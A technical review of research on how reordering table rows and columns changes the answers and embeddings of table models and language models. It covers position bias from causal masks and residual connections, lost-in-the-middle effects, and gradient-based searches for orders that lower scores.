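### When order helps a model read the table

If Gardner and colleagues are right, the original column order is useful without being a spurious cue. Putting a stock's high and low prices together may make them easier to compare without revealing the answer. This would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that Qwen Coder did worse when they interleaved the records of different groups.

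The two effects should lead to different mistakes. A model that relies on a spurious cue should favour the positions that were usually correct in training. Training it on data with the opposite skew should reverse that preference, as it did for the dense retrievers. A model that benefits from a readable layout should do worse when related cells are far apart, but its mistakes need not favour any particular position.

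Reversing the columns could help tell the effects apart, because it changes their positions but keeps neighbouring columns together. If accuracy fell after a random shuffle but not after a reversal, the more likely cause would be that the shuffle separated related columns. A drop after reversal would be harder to interpret in a decoder-only model, because reversing the columns also changes which cells can attend to which under the causal mask.

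Sorting can also be useful without being misleading. A person who sees that a table is sorted by gold medals can read the winner from the top row. A model can safely do the same if it checks the medal column first, but the order becomes a spurious cue if it skips that check.

### Order that a model has memorised

A model may also do better with one order because it was trained on the data in that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses this to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test questions, by comparing the probability the model gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions.

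If a file's published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on it, the model should not assign that order a systematically higher probability than a random shuffle. The published order then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable when compared with 999 shuffles. If the model assigns it a clearly higher probability than the shuffles, that is evidence that the model was trained on the file.

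The test could detect contamination in models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters, with test sets of only 1,000 examples, and when the data had appeared only a few times in training. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, using multilingual benchmarks, and found contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma.

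The same thing could happen with the rows of a public table. If a model has memorised a Wikipedia table in its published order, shuffling the rows may make that memory harder to use, which could lower the model's accuracy even if it has no general preference for early or late rows. But the probability test would not work on a sorted table, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sorted list than to a shuffled one even if it never saw the sorted list in training.

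### Did training data cause TAPAS's late-row preference?

Yang and colleagues' explanation, that training biased the model towards values near the end of a table, is plausible but is supported only by the song example. A model that picked one of the two rows at random each time would also choose the lower row both times in a quarter of cases.

The closest thing to a test of the cause was training TAPAS with shuffled copies of its training tables. With 16 copies of each table, the variation percentage fell from 14.0% to 7.0%. This suggests that the original training data had contributed to the model's order sensitivity. But it doesn't show that the data favoured late rows in particular, and the extra copies may also have helped by making the training data more varied.

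*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, similarly suggests that the models it tested had learned position cues from training data with fixed answer orders. Shuffling the options lowered the scores of all three models, with Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score falling by 24 points. This evidence is also indirect, because the study did not train any models on different orders.

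Yu and colleagues' method could directly test Yang and colleagues' explanation on TAPAS. One copy of the model could train on tables with most of the answers in early rows, and another on tables with most of the answers in late rows. If each copy favoured the rows that usually held the answer in its own training data, this would support the explanation. If both copies still favoured late rows, the preference would probably come from the architecture or from earlier pretraining.

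## Does the transformer favour some positions before it is trained?

A model can learn from its training data to favour certain positions, but its architecture may favour some positions even before training. In a language model, the most likely cause is the causal mask, which provides information about the order of the input and gives early tokens more routes to the output than late ones.

### How the causal mask reveals the order

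*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the mask is enough to recover the order, using only one attention head in the first layer. This head gives every token the same key, so each token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. It gives the marker that opens the sequence a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0. The token at position t therefore averages a single 1 and t − 1 zeros, which comes to 1/t, or 0.1 for the tenth token. The layer's feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token separately, can then turn 1/t into t.

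Later layers can use these numbers to compute the distance between two tokens. For example, if the query at position t contains 1 and −t, and the key at position i contains i and 1, their dot product is i − t. The attention score can then depend on this distance, as it does under RoPE.

Deleting position ids does not hide the order of a table's rows, because moving a row changes how many tokens come before it, and the model can in effect count them. Without the causal mask, every token in a sequence of n tokens would average the whole sequence and get the same value, 1/n.

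The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained small decoder-only models without positional encodings on ten tasks, including copying and reversing lists of words, which require knowing the order. On most of the tasks, the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the positional encodings from language models that had already learned to use them. After brief further training, the models kept their abilities at their original context length.

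Wu and colleagues argue in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask only makes the model use early tokens more, and does not imitate a positional encoding. They trained small networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding. These networks learned to favour the beginning of a list even when the relevant item in the training data was always in the middle or always last. But they had no feed-forward parts between attention layers and no opening marker in the input. The construction in Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof uses both, so the experiment does not contradict the proof.

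### Why depth favours the first tokens

A model can encode a token's position without favouring that token. The preference for early tokens appears when several layers of masked attention are stacked. Suppose each token in a sequence of four attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. After the first layer, the last token is a mixture of all four, with a share of 0.25 for each.

In the second layer, the last token again takes a quarter of each of the four vectors, but these vectors are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the last token is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.521. Tokens 2 and 3 have shares of 0.271 and 0.146. Token 4 is present only in the fourth vector, so its share is ¼ × ¼ = 0.063.

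Without a mask, each share would stay at 0.25 however many layers the model had. TAPAS has no mask, so masking can't explain why it chose the lower row in both versions of the song table.

Wu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens when attention is not uniform. They assume that the size of the query and key matrices is bounded across layers, as is the combined effect of the value matrices. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, and under these assumptions the weight is always at least some minimum ε. Token 1 can attend only to itself, while every later token takes in at least a share ε of token 1 at each layer. As the number of layers grows, the share of token 1 approaches 100%. The share of any later token j shrinks exponentially, to at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ after t further layers, where C is a constant below 1.

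Positional encodings that weaken attention over long distances work against this. One such encoding, ALiBi, subtracts an amount m from the attention score for each token of distance. With it, the influence of a token x places back, after t + 1 layers, is proportional (up to constant factors) to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes by which information can move forward x places in t + 1 steps, where any step may leave it in place. The second factor is the penalty for distance. Adding layers adds routes, especially long ones, which moves the point of greatest influence further back. That point is about t/(eᵐ − 1) places before the last token. With m = 0.1, it is 19 places back in a three-layer network and 95 in an eleven-layer one.

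Wu and colleagues derived a similar formula for RoPE, assuming that the model relies on the pair of numbers that rotates most slowly. That pair turns by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the penalty for distance is much weaker than in ALiBi.

They tested these predictions on small networks whose training data placed the relevant item in every position equally often. Deeper networks favoured the beginning more, whatever their positional encoding. ALiBi and, to a lesser extent, RoPE reduced this preference.

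Neither formula explains why a model neglects the middle of its input. In each, influence peaks at one distance and falls on both sides. If the peak lies further back than the start of the prompt, the first token has the most influence and the last has the least. In the experiments, accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training data favoured both ends.

### Residual connections bring back the last token

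In the calculation above, each layer replaced a token's vector with the output of attention. A real transformer adds that output to the old vector, which bypasses the attention step through a residual connection. Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out this connection.

Suppose each layer makes a token's new vector from half its old vector and half its attention output. Over two layers, a quarter of the last token's final vector has skipped attention both times, half has gone through it once, and a quarter has gone through it twice. The share of token 4 is then ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391. The share of token 1 is ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.521 = 0.255. The table shows these shares and what happens with more layers or less attention:

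| Layers | Attention's part in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.670 | 0.186 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.626 |

The second and fourth rows are U-shaped, with the largest shares at the two ends. In the third row, the extra layers remove the U shape, and the first token dominates again.

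The U resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in between. For example, *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Vicuna-7B on sets of 20 documents, one of which held the answer. The model's accuracy was 58.0% when that document came first, 46.7% when it was tenth and 58.0% when it was last.

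### Comparing the calculation with trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, did the same kind of calculation for real models, with a different mixture of attention and residual connection at each layer. If λₜ is attention's part in layer t and Aₜ is the matrix of attention weights, the layer's effect is

Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ

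where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. Multiplying these matrices together gives each token's share in the last one, a calculation known as attention rollout.

Their first results are for a fixed number of layers and assume that later tokens tend to attend to later positions. Under this assumption, adding layers shifts influence towards the start of the prompt. Stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The assumption held almost exactly for the averaged attention of the models they tested. It was violated in about 0.4% of the comparisons for RoPE models and far fewer for ALiBi models.

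They also worked out what happens as the number of layers grows without limit. Under boundedness conditions like Wu and colleagues', the outcome depends on whether the sum of the λₜ is finite. If the sum is infinite, as it is for any fixed λ above zero, all influence ends up on the first token. If it is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Real models have finitely many layers, so neither result applies exactly, but the sum still indicates how far influence has moved towards the start. The sum is 3 in the third row of the table above and 0.6 in the fourth.

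Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory by comparing its predictions with the measured influence of each token in 256-token passages. They defined a token's influence as the effect of a tiny change in its input vector on the probability of the model's predicted next token. They tested ten pretrained models, with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, on each of three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings.

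The error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the passage's length. The theory's error averaged 0.09, or about 23 tokens. Leaving out the residual connections raised it to 0.62, and setting λ to one half in every layer raised it to 0.60. Erasing each token's vector, instead of changing it slightly, gave similar results. In passages of 2,048 tokens, the theory still did best for every model, although a λ of one half was almost as good for MPT-7B and BLOOM-7B1.

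They also used the theory to predict the effects of changing a model. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 and, in a separate test, by 1.2, leaving the residual connections alone. In all 12 cases, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would rise or fall at each end of the passage, although four of the 24 measured changes were too small to rule out no effect. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, multiplying by 0.8 lowered the influence of the first 26 tokens by 0.74 percentage points, while the theory predicted a drop of 1.21.

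This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections shapes a trained model's influence profile. But it can't show how much of the profile existed before training, because the λ values came from trained models, as did the attention patterns for the RoPE models.

### The profile of an untrained model

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this problem by studying models with random weights. In a wide network with random weights, the queries and keys are unrelated and attention scores are close to zero, so each token attends almost equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The uniform attention in the four-token example is therefore a reasonable model of an untrained transformer. RoPE makes no difference before training, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution.

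For a long prompt and a network with H layers but no residual connections, Chowdhury derived the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

A value of 1 means that the token has an equal share of the influence. With two layers, the formula gives 2.3 one tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.69 at the midpoint and 0.11 at nine tenths. Residual connections turn this curve into a weighted sum of the curves for 1 to H layers and add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where α is the weight given to attention in each layer.

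Chowdhury then measured influence in an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between the formula and the measurements was 0.99. Removing RoPE barely changed the profile. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use absolute positional encodings, also had a U-shaped profile.

However, the right-hand side of this U is only one token wide. Everywhere else, influence falls steadily from the start of the prompt to the end. When the question follows the documents, the last token belongs to the question, so the last document should have the least influence of all the documents according to the formula. Yet Vicuna-7B was as accurate when the answer was in the last document as when it was in the first. The untrained profile can help explain an advantage for the start of a prompt, but the last document's advantage must have another source, such as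 training or a positional encoding that starts to matter once the weights are no longer random.

Chowdhury's measurements of the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B fit this explanation. In the trained model, the high influence at the end covered roughly the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, instead of only the last token as in the untrained model. The trained model also had spikes where one document ended and another began, which the untrained model did not have.

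After pretraining, the middle still had less influence than the ends, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had risen from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury also trained a new copy of the model for 100 steps, and the dip in the middle became deeper relative to the end. Each step used one sequence, drawn from a pool of 50 documents, so this is weak evidence about a full training run.

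Chowdhury suggests that the dip persists because the middle positions also receive a weaker training signal, so the model is slower to learn to use them. But a transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position, so what it learns from a fact near the start of one text can help it find a fact in the middle of another.

### Is the middle lost because of architecture or data?

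Chowdhury calls the neglect of the middle "a structural inevitability", but also writes that training might overcome it. Other theoretical work doesn't support the claim that it is inevitable. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, proved that a U-shaped profile follows if the size of each effect and the correlations between the effects meet certain conditions. They stress that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U shape for every set of weights and every kind of data.

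Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens, in which tokens 2 and 3 each direct at least 98% of their attention to token 2. The model has a causal mask and residual connections, and it meets the assumption about later tokens. Yet token 2 ends up with 84% of the influence on the last token, compared with 2% for token 1 and 14% for token 3 itself. Nothing would make an untrained model attend to the middle token this way, but a trained model can learn to do so when that token holds the answer.

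The training task strongly affects how well a model recalls items at different positions. In the list experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, models that trained only on recalling whole lists had nearly perfect recall at every position. When models also trained on recalling the last few items, their recall became U-shaped, weaker in the middle than at either end. GPT-2 and Llama models have a causal mask and residual connections whichever task they learn, so these features did not make poor recall of the middle unavoidable. However, the lists had only 64 items, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer.

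More training on long texts also helps a large model. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through such training and tested it on facts hidden in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. At first, the model gave especially low probabilities to the correct answer when the fact was 30% to 80% of the way through the input. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

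The most direct test comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned existing models to remove the dip. They put the document with the answer in a random place among 20 and shuffled the others. They then trained the model to give the answer it had given when it saw the relevant document alone. For Vicuna-7B, this took 2,287 examples and added trainable weights equal to 0.25% of the model's size. On 735 questions set aside for a final test, accuracy changed as follows:

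| Position of the document with the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| 15 | 48.2% | 64.5% |
| 20 | 58.0% | 65.7% |

The small loss at position 1 was within the margin of error. Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised accuracy at the worst position in all 12 comparisons, and three of the resulting curves were statistically indistinguishable from flat. The layers, masks and residual connections were the same as before, so they can't have made the dip inevitable.

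But the architecture still affected the result. Vicuna-7B's accuracy now rose towards the end of the prompt, and Ma, Wang and colleagues traced this to RoPE. Making the rotation between neighbouring tokens smaller flattened the fine-tuned model's curve but deepened the dip in the original model's. The slope was absent with ten documents, and with 20 documents in a version of Vicuna built for longer inputs.

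These experiments suggest that architecture makes some positions easier to use at first, while training largely determines whether the model neglects the others. They don't show that fine-tuning flattens the influence profile, because influence and accuracy are different. A model may be insensitive to most tokens in the middle of ordinary text and still find the one there that answers a question. Measuring influence and accuracy before and after fine-tuning would show whether accuracy can become flat across positions while influence remains U-shaped.

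Before training, the influence of each row in a table also depends on how much text precedes the table in the prompt. Under Chowdhury's formula for two layers without residual connections, a row 60% of the way through the prompt has nearly five times the influence of a row at 90%. The formula assumes uniform attention, which trained models don't have, so this ratio can't predict how often moving a row will change an answer, and measuring that requires tests on tables.

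## How much do answers change when a table's rows and columns are reordered?

In 2022, Yang and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the tables in SQA's test set and ran four versions of TAPAS on the original and shuffled tables. Two of the versions had extra pretraining on synthetic data. All figures are percentages of questions:

| TAPAS version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | VP | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
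|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.1 | 57.4 | 14.0 | 9 | 5 |
| Large | 66.8 | 60.5 | 15.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Base, extra pretraining | 67.5 | 61.0 | 14.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Large, extra pretraining | 70.6 | 66.1 | 10.8 | 8 | 3 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. The share of answers that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right add up to the VP, and the first exceeds the second by the accuracy drop. For the base version, the right-to-wrong share is therefore (14.0 + 3.7)/2, or about 9%. These figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues report medians of five training runs.

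TAPAS's accuracy fell by 3.7 to 6.5 points. Depending on the version, it lost between a ninth and a sixth of the answers it had originally got right, but the drop in accuracy was smaller because it also got some questions right that it had previously got wrong. Errors in the shuffled test set can't explain these changes, because TableFormer, Yang and colleagues' order-blind model, had a VP of only 0.1% to 0.2% on the same tables. They attribute this small variation to a few tables with duplicate columns.

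### Selecting cells and judging statements

In TabFact, another benchmark, models classify statements about Wikipedia tables as true or false. Shuffling the tables lowered TAPAS's score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Part of this difference from SQA may come from gains and losses cancelling out. TabFact has only two possible verdicts, so every wrong verdict that changes becomes right. In SQA, where the model selects cells, a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer, so gains are less likely to make up for losses. Yang and colleagues don't report VP for TabFact, so the number of verdicts that changed is unknown.

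There are also reasons to expect a real difference. TAPAS classifies a statement using the vector of a marker at the start of the input, which stays in place when the table is reordered, but the scores it uses to select cells can depend on each cell's position. In SQA, an answer is also correct only if the model selects exactly the right cells. The questions come in sequences of about three, and later ones often build on earlier answers, so one mistake can lead to another.

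After reordering, three of the four TAPAS versions lost more points on TabFact's complex statements, which usually compare or count several rows, than on its simple ones. The largest model with extra pretraining lost 1.9 points on complex statements and 0.3 on simple ones.

### Language models trained to read tables

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could learn to be consistent from training on table questions. Their benchmark, StructQA, has 7,500 simple questions about 500 Wikipedia tables, such as which value is in a given row and column. They trained Llama 2-7B on the original tables in three ways and then shuffled the rows and columns of the test tables:

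| What the training changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few vectors added to the prompt | 37.8% | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 45.9% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| All of the model's weights | 62.0% | 42.9% | 51.5% |

More thorough training made the model more accurate and more consistent, but it also increased the drop, which reached 19 points in the last row. Even with this training, the model changed nearly half its answers when the table was reordered.

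Consistency can be misleading because, as Li, Ye and colleagues point out, a model that is nearly always wrong can easily be consistent. TAPAS gave the same answer after reordering for 65.5% of StructQA's questions, more than any version of Llama 2 in the table, but its accuracy was only 4.7%.

The StructQA results may exaggerate the effect of order. Four of StructQA's five question types involve identifying a row, usually by number. Shuffling changes the correct answer if "row 3" means the third row in the table, but not if the number is part of the row's text and moves with it.

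Li, Ye and colleagues also trained three versions of TAMO, a system that adds a separate table encoder to Llama 2. Before the shuffle, these three versions and the fully trained text-only model had accuracies ranging from 59.1% to 69.4%. Afterwards, all four scored between 42.8% and 43.7%. Because these later scores are so close, it seems that something limited accuracy after the shuffle, possibly questions that no longer had a valid answer.

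Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RoTA*, found a much smaller drop when they kept the first column in place to preserve the row identifier. Their copy of TAMO fell from 59.9% to 53.3%, compared with 59.1% to 43.5% in the original experiment. They also shuffled only the text, not the input to the table encoder, so keeping the first column in place may not explain the whole difference.

### What one random shuffle does to stronger models

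Xing and colleagues tested two models that reason before answering (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1) and two that do not (GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3) on shuffled tables from MMTU. For both kinds of model, performance fell when the rows were shuffled, fell further when the columns were shuffled instead, and was lowest when both were shuffled.

The experiment may understate the effect of column order, because Xing and colleagues left the three leftmost columns of every table, which often identify the record, in place. A table with four columns kept its original column order, and one with 11 columns, the average in MMTU, had 8! = 40,320 possible orders instead of about 40 million. On the other hand, some of MMTU's 25 tasks depend on position, such as giving the row and column number of a value. For those tasks, a changed answer after a shuffle may be correct.

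*The Power of Order*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, gives more detailed figures for three benchmarks: WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), which has complex questions about Wikipedia tables; TATQA, which has questions about financial reports; and FeTaQA, which asks for answers in full sentences. The tables were small, averaging 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns. The scores below are for WTQ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B are the instruction-tuned versions.

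| Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Rows reversed | Columns reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

After a single random shuffle of both rows and columns, GPT-4o lost 18% of its score and Llama-3.1-8B lost 33%. The stronger models lost a smaller share of their scores, but at least as many points. TableLLM-8B's score fell from 0.33 to 0.23, even though the model was fine-tuned for table questions.

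The figures for the worst of 20 shuffles need more caution than those for one random shuffle. For each question, Dong and colleagues kept the order that gave the lowest score. If a model's answers also vary when the order stays the same, the lowest of 20 scores partly reflects that random variation. Sending the original table 20 times and keeping the lowest score would show how large this effect is. In the figures for one random shuffle, the variation should largely average out over many questions.

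The size of the effect depended on the benchmark. One random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.28 on TATQA, from 0.96 to 0.68, but by only 0.04 on FeTaQA. Questions that require calculation may be more sensitive to reordering than lookups, since 43% of TATQA's questions are numeric, while 68% of FeTaQA's are lookups.

Another possibility is that row order sometimes matters in TATQA. In a financial report, a row labelled "Total" or "Other" often gets its meaning from the rows above it. Dong and colleagues searched the questions for words such as "first", "last" and "top", checked the matches by hand, and removed the questions that depended on order. These made up 3.0% of the questions in WTQ, 0.6% in FeTaQA and none in TATQA. But searching the questions can't find tables whose rows depend on their neighbours. Reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's TATQA score by just 0.01, but a reversal keeps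 a total next to the rows it sums, so this result doesn't rule out the problem.

### What the scores measure

The scores in *The Power of Order* measure how closely answers match reference answers, not the percentage that are correct. Gemini-2.5 rated each match from 0 to 1. Its prompt included the question but not the table, so reordering the table could change a rating only by changing the answer. On 500 examples, its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the average ratings of ten people.

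GPT-4o's score of 0.95 on WTQ therefore doesn't mean that it answered 95% of the questions correctly. For comparison, Li, Ye and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.1% on the same benchmark for GPT-4.1, a newer model. Nor does GPT-4o's drop of 0.17 mean that 17% of its answers became wrong, since some may have lost part of their score for being less clear or less complete.

Gemini-2.5 was also one of the models tested. A bias toward its own style could have raised its scores, but probably both before and after the shuffle, with less effect on the difference. A second judge from another company would help check this.

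### Searching for the worst order

A random shuffle shows what happens with a typical order, but some orders may be much worse. Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as tables grow. A table with 8 data rows and 8 columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, possible orders, so testing one per second would take about 52 years for a single question. A table with 9 data rows and 9 columns has about 130 billion.

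Dong and colleagues therefore used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the model's loss. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, so they searched for an order that raises the loss. But gradients describe the effect of small changes, and two rows can't be partly swapped.

The search gets around this with soft permutations, which can partly move a row. For two rows, an example is

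D = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7]

The first position receives 70% of the first row's token vectors mixed with 30% of the second row's, and the second position receives the reverse. Each row and column of the matrix D sums to 1. An ordinary permutation is the special case where every entry is 0 or 1.

The search goes through these steps:

1. It starts with two grids of unrestricted numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. It makes every number positive and then rescales the rows and columns of each grid in turn until they all sum to 1. The header stays on top.
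2. It applies the resulting soft permutations to the table's token vectors. Position ids and attention masks can't be mixed in this way, so for those it uses the nearest real permutation.
3. It calculates the loss on the correct answer and changes the numbers in the two grids to increase it, repeating this 20 times.
4. It converts the final soft permutations into real ones and gives the model the reordered table.

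Finally, the search chooses the permutation with the largest total weight in D. In the example, leaving the rows in place gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and swapping them gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the rows stay in place.

There is a risk that the search will find a mixture that confuses the model but doesn't resemble any real order. To prevent this, it maximises

L − 10·H(D_row) − 10·H(D_col), where H(D) = −Σ Dᵢⱼ ln Dᵢⱼ

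L is the loss and H is the entropy, which is 0 for a real permutation and about 1.22 for the example above. The penalty therefore pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. On FeTaQA, the search lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.30 to 0.18 without the penalty and to 0.14 with it.

On WTQ, the search lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.47 to 0.26. A single random shuffle lowered it to 0.33, which is two thirds of that drop. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combined and altered the most harmful orders without using gradients, lowered it to 0.29.

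This search can miss the worst possible order because it may stop at one that is worse than similar orders, even if a very different order would be worse still. It also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so Dong and colleagues ran it only on open models. Of the methods they tried on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, the evolutionary search did the most harm, lowering WTQ scores to 0.63 and 0.60, respectively.

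The main version also requires the correct answer. A second version looks for orders that change the model's output as much as possible, whether or not the original output was right. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score to 0.28, almost as low as the main version did. So someone could look for harmful orders, or test a model for them, without a set of correct answers.

### Inside one failure

Dong and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B's attention on one WTQ question about which sports competition had the largest average match attendance. The answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. The model got this right with the original table but wrong with the order found by the search.

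They measured how much attention the tokens of the model's answer gave to two key cells in the middle layers. They also measured attention between tokens within the table, across the model's layers:

| Attention from | Attention to | Original order | Harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The cell naming the correct competition | 0.0149 | 0.0032 |
| The answer | The cell with its attendance | 0.0082 | 0.0025 |
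| The start of a row | The end of the previous row | 0.0174 | 0.0261 |
| Tokens in a row | Tokens in the same row | 0.0093 | 0.0086 |

The first two measurements suggest that reordering made the model attend less to the correct row. The third suggests that the model relied more on cells that were next to each other in the text but belonged to different records.

However, this is a single example, and the lower attention from the answer to the correct row could be a result of the different answer instead of its cause. The model gave a short explanation and named the competition when it had the original table, but with the reordered table it copied out most of the rows and ended with "The maximum value in average Match attendance is 62". An answer that copies many rows will spread its attention over many cells. Comparing attention at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written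 anything, would avoid this problem.

The ending also suggests the model may have found the right number but stopped before completing it or naming the competition. The judge scored the answer 0.1, which is reasonable for an answer that names no competition, but the model may have erred more in presenting the result than in finding it.

### Rows and columns compared

Most of the evidence suggests that column order matters more than row order in language models, which fits the fact that only moving a column rearranges the cells within each record. *The Power of Order* allows a direct comparison, because Dong and colleagues also ran the search on rows alone and on columns alone:

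| Model and benchmark | Original order | Worst row order found | Worst column order found | Worst order found for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WTQ | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, FeTaQA | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Across ten open models and three benchmarks, the column search hurt performance more than the row search in 25 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other five, even though it had far fewer orders to choose from. A typical WTQ table, with ten rows and five columns, has about 3.6 million row orders but only 120 column orders.

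On all three benchmarks, reversing the columns also lowered the scores of the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 at least as much as reversing the rows, and usually much more. Reversal keeps neighbouring columns together, so separating related columns can't explain these drops. One possible cause is the causal mask, since the model now has to process a record's details before its name, which is usually in the first column.

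Reordering rows and columns together can also lower a model's score much more than reordering only one of them. In the last line of the table, the worst row order found lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.02 and the worst column order by 0.05, but the worst combined order found lowered it by 0.19. Even a random shuffle of both lowered it by 0.09, more than the worst order found for either alone. A test that reorders only rows or only columns can therefore miss most of a model's sensitivity to order.

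Zeng and colleagues found a different pattern on StructQA. Shuffling rows lowered the accuracy of their system, RoTA, by 5.2 points, and shuffling columns lowered it by 5.1. For their copy of TAMO, the drops were 5.1 and 3.7 points. The test design may explain this pattern, since most StructQA questions identify a row and the first column always stayed in place.

### When the output is an embedding

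Some systems use a table model to produce embeddings instead of answers. An embedding is a vector that represents a table, column or row. Pang, Jian and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRL-BENCH* that a system can compute these vectors once and reuse them for many tasks, such as searching a large collection of tables. If someone later saves the same table with its rows in another order, its new vector should still be close to the old one.

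*Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) describes a test of this that compares each table with two altered copies. One copy has its rows, columns or both reordered, which leaves the meaning unchanged. The other keeps the layout, but the values within some columns are shuffled separately, which breaks up the records. An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the reordered copy than to the shuffled one.

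With the song table, the second version could list "Ghetto Queen" (5:00) before "Screwed Up" (5:02). The third could keep the titles in their original order but swap the lengths, so that "Screwed Up" has 5:00. The second version contains the same facts as the original, while the third gets both lengths wrong.

Only two of the encoders, HyTrel and TARTE, scored close to 100% in all nine versions of the test, which varied what moved and how much. *TEmBed-T* (2026) reports a similar test in which transformer encoders scored at or below chance on tables with a rich vocabulary. A score below chance means the encoders usually placed the table with false records closer to the original than they placed the reordered table with true records.

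Reordering whole rows or columns moves many tokens, while swapping a few values moves only some. An encoder that follows the order of the text will therefore treat the reordering as the larger change, even though only the swap makes records false. A method that only counts the words in a table gives the original, reordered and swapped versions the same vector, so it can't tell true records from false ones. To handle both changes correctly, an encoder has to ignore the order of the rows and columns but preserve which values belong together.

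An encoder that is sensitive to order can still be useful. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, BERT, a general text model that numbers its tokens from start to end, identified the type of data in a column better than any of the specialised table encoders. Its F1 score was 0.926, compared with 0.868 for TAPAS. The words alone often show what type of data a column contains, such as cities or dates, so row order may matter little for that task.

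### Newer models and models that use code

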